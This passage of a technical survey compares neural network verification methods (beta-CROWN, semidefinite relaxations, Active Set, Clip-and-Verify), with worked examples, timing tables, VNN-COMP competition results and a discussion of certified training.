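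In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) set both kinds of relaxation aside because of their size, without testing them. They write that the SDP has a quadratic number of variables, and that the relaxations from strong mixed integer formulations have either a quadratic number of variables or a potentially exponential number of constraints. These counts are right, but separation lets a solver use the exponentially many constraints without listing them all.

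Their own method solves the triangle program. It gives each layer its own copy of the values it shares with the next layer, attaches multipliers to any disagreement between the copies, and solves each layer's part with a formula. Bunel and colleagues list what this offers over a general linear programming solver:

- It runs on a GPU and solves several hundred linear programs at once.
- It uses the structure of convolutions, which general solvers often treat as ordinary matrices.
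- It can stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

A specialised solver can offer the same advantages for a tighter relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues published one for the SDP later in 2020, and De Palma and colleagues did so for the subset inequalities in 2021. Bunel co-wrote both papers. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues had meanwhile shown that even bound propagation can use the subset inequalities.

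Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, could compare their verifier with these solvers, and they raise more practical objections. They accept that the subset inequalities are tighter, but argue that in most settings the extra computation and the difficulty of implementing them efficiently cancel the benefit. For example, the masked convolutions need custom low-level code. In one comparison, the available Active Set code could not run on two of the seven networks because they pad the image unevenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe semidefinite bounds as typically the tightest, but say they require a great deal of computation, since even the first-order GPU method takes two to three hours for a single property.

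### How β-CROWN uses splits

When branch and bound splits a neuron, each branch gains a constraint on the neuron's pre-activation v, either v ≥ 0 or v ≤ 0. A linear program can include this constraint. Ordinary bound propagation replaces the neuron's ReLU with v or 0 but cannot use the constraint itself, so its bound may come from an input outside the branch.

Take the two-neuron network with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and maximise z₁ − z₂ in the branch where the second neuron is active. There z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the upper line for z₁ gives

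z₁ − z₂ ≤ −½x₁ + 1.5x₂ + ε.

The right side reaches 3ε at (−ε, ε), but x₁ − x₂ is negative there, so the second neuron is inactive and the input belongs to the other branch.

β-CROWN adds the constraint's left side, multiplied by a number β ≥ 0. Throughout the branch x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) cannot make the bound invalid. With β = 1, the right side becomes ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ε, whose maximum over the box is 2ε. This is the true maximum in the branch, at (ε, ε).

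In a deep network, the backward pass adds each β to its neuron's coefficient when it reaches that layer, which takes almost no extra work. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best multipliers and lower slopes, the resulting bound equals the optimum of the triangle program with all split constraints, if both use the same limits on the neurons. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the method can stop early. In their experiments it takes 20 gradient steps.

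Recomputing the limits on all hidden neurons after every split could also tighten them. Wang and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they compute the limits once at the start and afterwards update only those of the split neurons. This makes the bounds looser but lets the search get through more subproblems, and it worked better on most of their networks.

### One tight bound or many loose ones

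Suppose a loose bound takes 0.5 milliseconds, which is roughly β-CROWN's average on a small network when a GPU processes about a thousand subproblems at once. Suppose also that a tight bound settles a problem without any split, while the loose bound settles it only after k splits on every branch. The loose method then has to bound 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems:

| Splits on every branch | Loose bounds | Total time |
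|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1 s |
| 15 | 65,535 | 33 s |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 17 minutes |
| 25 | 67 million | 9 hours |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 35 years |

A tight bound that takes 30 milliseconds is the better choice if the loose one needs at least five splits. A tight bound that takes three hours, like the first-order SDP, is better only if the loose one needs at least 24. Each doubling of the tight bound's running time raises this threshold by one split, so an SDP solver that was a thousand times faster would lower it from 24 to 14. If the tight method has to split too, the threshold applies to the difference between the two methods' split depths.

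Real search trees are uneven, so the comparison needs measurements. Wang and colleagues give times and subproblem counts for Base, the CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs on which De Palma and colleagues had tested Active Set. The last column divides the average time by the average count:

| Bounding method | Unfinished after an hour | Average time | Subproblems | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
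| Triangle program, general solver | 36% | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 2.3 s |
| Active Set, subset inequalities | 7% | 382 s | 12,005 | 32 ms |
| β-CROWN, same branching rule | 6% | 226 s | 509,609 | 0.44 ms |
| β-CROWN, better branching rule | 3% | 118 s | 208,018 | 0.57 ms |

An Active Set bound takes about 70 times as long as a β-CROWN bound. Most of the subproblems counted come from problems that hit the time limit, so the counts don't measure how many each method needs to finish a problem. If each unfinished problem counts as an hour, they account for 216 seconds of β-CROWN's 226-second average. The finished problems then took about 11 seconds each with β-CROWN and 140 seconds with Active Set. At the rates in the table, β-CROWN needed about 24,000 subproblems per finished problem and Active Set about 4,400. The tighter relaxation made the trees five or six times smaller, but they would have to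 be about 70 times smaller to match β-CROWN's running time.

This estimate is rough because both methods take time to start up and the Active Set figures come from De Palma and colleagues' own runs. The GPU explains only part of the difference, since β-CROWN still averaged 249 seconds on a single CPU core with the better branching rule. The result also depends on which solver Active Set is compared with. Active Set, with its tighter bounds, did better on all three networks than the same group's solver for the big-M relaxation. β-CROWN beat Active Set by computing the looser bound much faster.

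### β-CROWN against semidefinite certification

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on seven convolutional networks from Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images certified, with β-CROWN's average time per image:

| Network | Withstood PGD | CROWN, no splits | First-order SDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 76.5% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5%, 21 s |
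| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5%, 32 s |
| CNN-B-Adv-4, CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0%, 12 s |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 35.5% | 39.6% | 44.0%, 6 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.0%, 6 s |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 23.5% | 39.6% | 41.5%, 50 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 38.0% | 47.8% | 50.5%, 6 s |

β-CROWN certifies more images on every network. Wang and colleagues copied the SDP figures from the original paper, which used 500 test images, while they used 200 for the other methods. A lead of a few points on one network could therefore be chance, but the leads of 27 and 14 points in the first two rows are too large for that.

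Wang and colleagues describe β-CROWN as three orders of magnitude faster than the SDP. They base this on an estimate that the SDP needs more than 20 hours per image, assuming two to three hours for every wrong class. That is probably too high for a typical image, because Dathathri and colleagues reported that runs on a convolutional network took at most three hours and that most finished sooner. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods more directly, by computing bounds for a single wrong class on 100 random images for each of two networks. β-CROWN gave the better bound on every image and was about 60 times as fast, taking 3 minutes where the SDP took an average of 178.

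These results depend on the first-order solver as well as the relaxation. On CNN-A-Adv-4, even a single CROWN pass, which took under a second, certified slightly more images than the SDP, and Wang and colleagues mention that the SDP solver sometimes has trouble converging.

The layer-wise SDP of Batten and colleagues, which they solved with an interior-point method, did better. They and Wang and colleagues both tested the fully connected MNIST networks from the ERAN toolbox, the former on 100 images and the latter on 1,000. To make up for the different images, the next table gives the number of certified images as a share of those that withstood an attack:

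| Network | Layer-wise SDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 82%, 545 s | 83%, 102 s |
| 6×200 | 96%, 2,133 s | 86%, 86 s |
| 9×100 | 41%, 470 s | 76%, 103 s |
| 9×200 | 46%, 1,874 s | 81%, 95 s |

One semidefinite bound per class is at least as good as a whole search on the two shallower networks, though it takes 5 to 25 times as long. It is much worse on the deeper ones. β-CROWN does well here partly because it uses mixed integer programming. Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time on these small networks using an exact solver to compute limits for some of the hidden neurons.

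BICCOS, which adds cuts to β-CROWN, has since widened the lead over the first-order SDP on at least three of the convolutional networks.

### Where splitting fails

Branch and bound can produce up to 2ᴺ subproblems for a network with N unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues write that in most real cases the search finishes or runs out of time before splitting every unstable neuron. They also concede that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including theirs, remain limited to models far smaller than those used for the ImageNet photo collection.

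Splitting helps least when the looseness is spread evenly over many neurons, as it can be for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. For example, suppose a network has 100 inputs with |x| ≤ 1, 100 neurons zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ), and the margin z₁ + … + z₁₀₀ − 12. The neuron outputs sum to at most 10, which happens when every input is 0.1, so the margin's true maximum is −2.

Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives zᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2. These bounds sum to at most 5 + 50 = 55. A split removes only one neuron's share of the error. In the branch where 80 neurons are inactive, the other 20 still give a bound of √20/2 + 10 = 12.2, which is too high to prove that the margin is negative. Branches with active neurons have even higher bounds, so every branch needs at least 81 splits. The search therefore has more than 2⁸¹ (about 2 × 10²⁴) subproblems.

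SDP-CROWN's offset for the whole layer gives the exact value of 10 without splitting. If each input could vary independently between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation would also give the exact sum, which would be 100. This contrast fits the tests on ConvLarge under a Euclidean limit, where SDP-CROWN certified about ten times as many images as GCP-CROWN with cuts and branch and bound.

### Clip-and-Verify

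For box perturbations, recent work has concentrated on using each split to tighten more bounds. Each split restricts the inputs a branch can contain, which could tighten the bounds on every other neuron. β-CROWN leaves most of these bounds unchanged because hidden neurons far outnumber outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them with little computation.

The earlier neuron with v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and inputs between 0 and 1 shows both techniques. In the branch where it is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, and since neither input exceeds 1, each must be at least 0.5. Relaxed clipping therefore shrinks the input box so that each input lies between 0.5 and 1. A second neuron, ReLU(0.4 − x₁), was unstable on the old box but is always inactive on the new one.

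The smaller box does not prove that a third neuron, ReLU(1.2 − x₁ − x₂), is inactive, because its pre-activation value is 0.2 at (0.5, 0.5). Complete clipping uses the constraint itself, which makes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 at least 0 in this branch. Adding that quantity to the pre-activation value gives −0.3, so the pre-activation value is at most −0.3 and this neuron is inactive too.

With one constraint, complete clipping has to find the best multiplier. The bound is a piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so sorting the points where the slope changes gives the exact answer in O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. For neurons in deeper layers, it takes the constraints from linear expressions that bound propagation has already computed.

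On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the limits on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. For complete clipping, Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU code with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten simplex iterations. One round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, at similar accuracy.

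Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. In the calculation above, a 96% reduction equals between four and five fewer splits on every branch. Tight relaxations are appealing in large part because they need fewer subproblems, and clipping achieves some of the same reduction while keeping each bound quick to compute.

### The verification competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and that α,β-CROWN, which by then included Clip-and-Verify, won.

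α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. The α,β-CROWN team describes its tool as GPU-accelerated linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. It tunes the slopes of the lower lines, uses the β multipliers for splits, and adds the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The description mentions neither a semidefinite program nor the subset inequalities. The tool still uses a mixed integer solver for smaller networks, with neuron limits from α-CROWN.

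Each team could choose among machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the others had fewer processors and a GPU. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU. Of the three tools that ran on the machine without one, two finished eleventh and twelfth.

The rules favour bounds that are quick to compute. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, which leaves an average of 3.6 minutes for each of 100 problems. At 178 minutes per property, the first-order SDP would finish only two in six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a solver that occasionally certifies a false claim because of rounding errors would also do badly. The ranking shows which tools solve the most problems within minutes, but gives little information about how tight a bound one could compute in a day.

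### Training for certifiability

In certified training, the verifier's bound is part of the loss, so the network learns to be easy to certify. Tighter bounds do not necessarily produce better networks. Salman and colleagues point out that Gowal and colleagues reached the best certified accuracy of the time with carefully tuned interval bounds, which are often loose.

Salman and colleagues' own measurements show that a tight certificate can come with a poor network. They trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons against the linear relaxation:

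| ε | Error on unaltered images | True robust error | Upper bound, triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 | 15.7% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 0.4 | 68.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% |

At ε = 0.3 the bound is almost exact, but the network misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits. This may be partly because these networks are small, and the table includes no network trained with interval bounds for comparison.

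Looser bounds often train better networks, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to continuity and sensitivity, two properties besides tightness. A bound is continuous if it changes gradually when the weights do, and its sensitivity is how strongly it reacts to small changes in the weights. Training moves the weights in small steps along the gradient, so it works badly if the bound jumps or if its gradient poorly approximates how the bound changes even a short distance away.

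CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line can make the bound jump. To keep the area between the two lines small, CROWN uses z ≥ v if U is greater than −L, and z ≥ 0 otherwise. Take a neuron whose pre-activation value ranges from b − 1 to b + 1, where b is a trainable constant, and suppose training minimizes an upper bound on −z. If b is slightly negative, CROWN uses z ≥ 0 and the bound is 0. If b is slightly positive, it uses z ≥ v and the bound is 1 − b, almost 1. For positive b, following the gradient increases b further, away from the smaller value across the jump. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0 in both cases.

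The triangle program keeps both lower lines and so has no such jump, which means discontinuity cannot explain every case in which a tighter relaxation trains a worse network. In 2024, Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and sharp bends. With this smoothing, training with tight relaxations outperformed the leading methods in many settings on the same network architecture. This suggests that the difficulty is in optimising the tighter bounds rather than in tightness itself.
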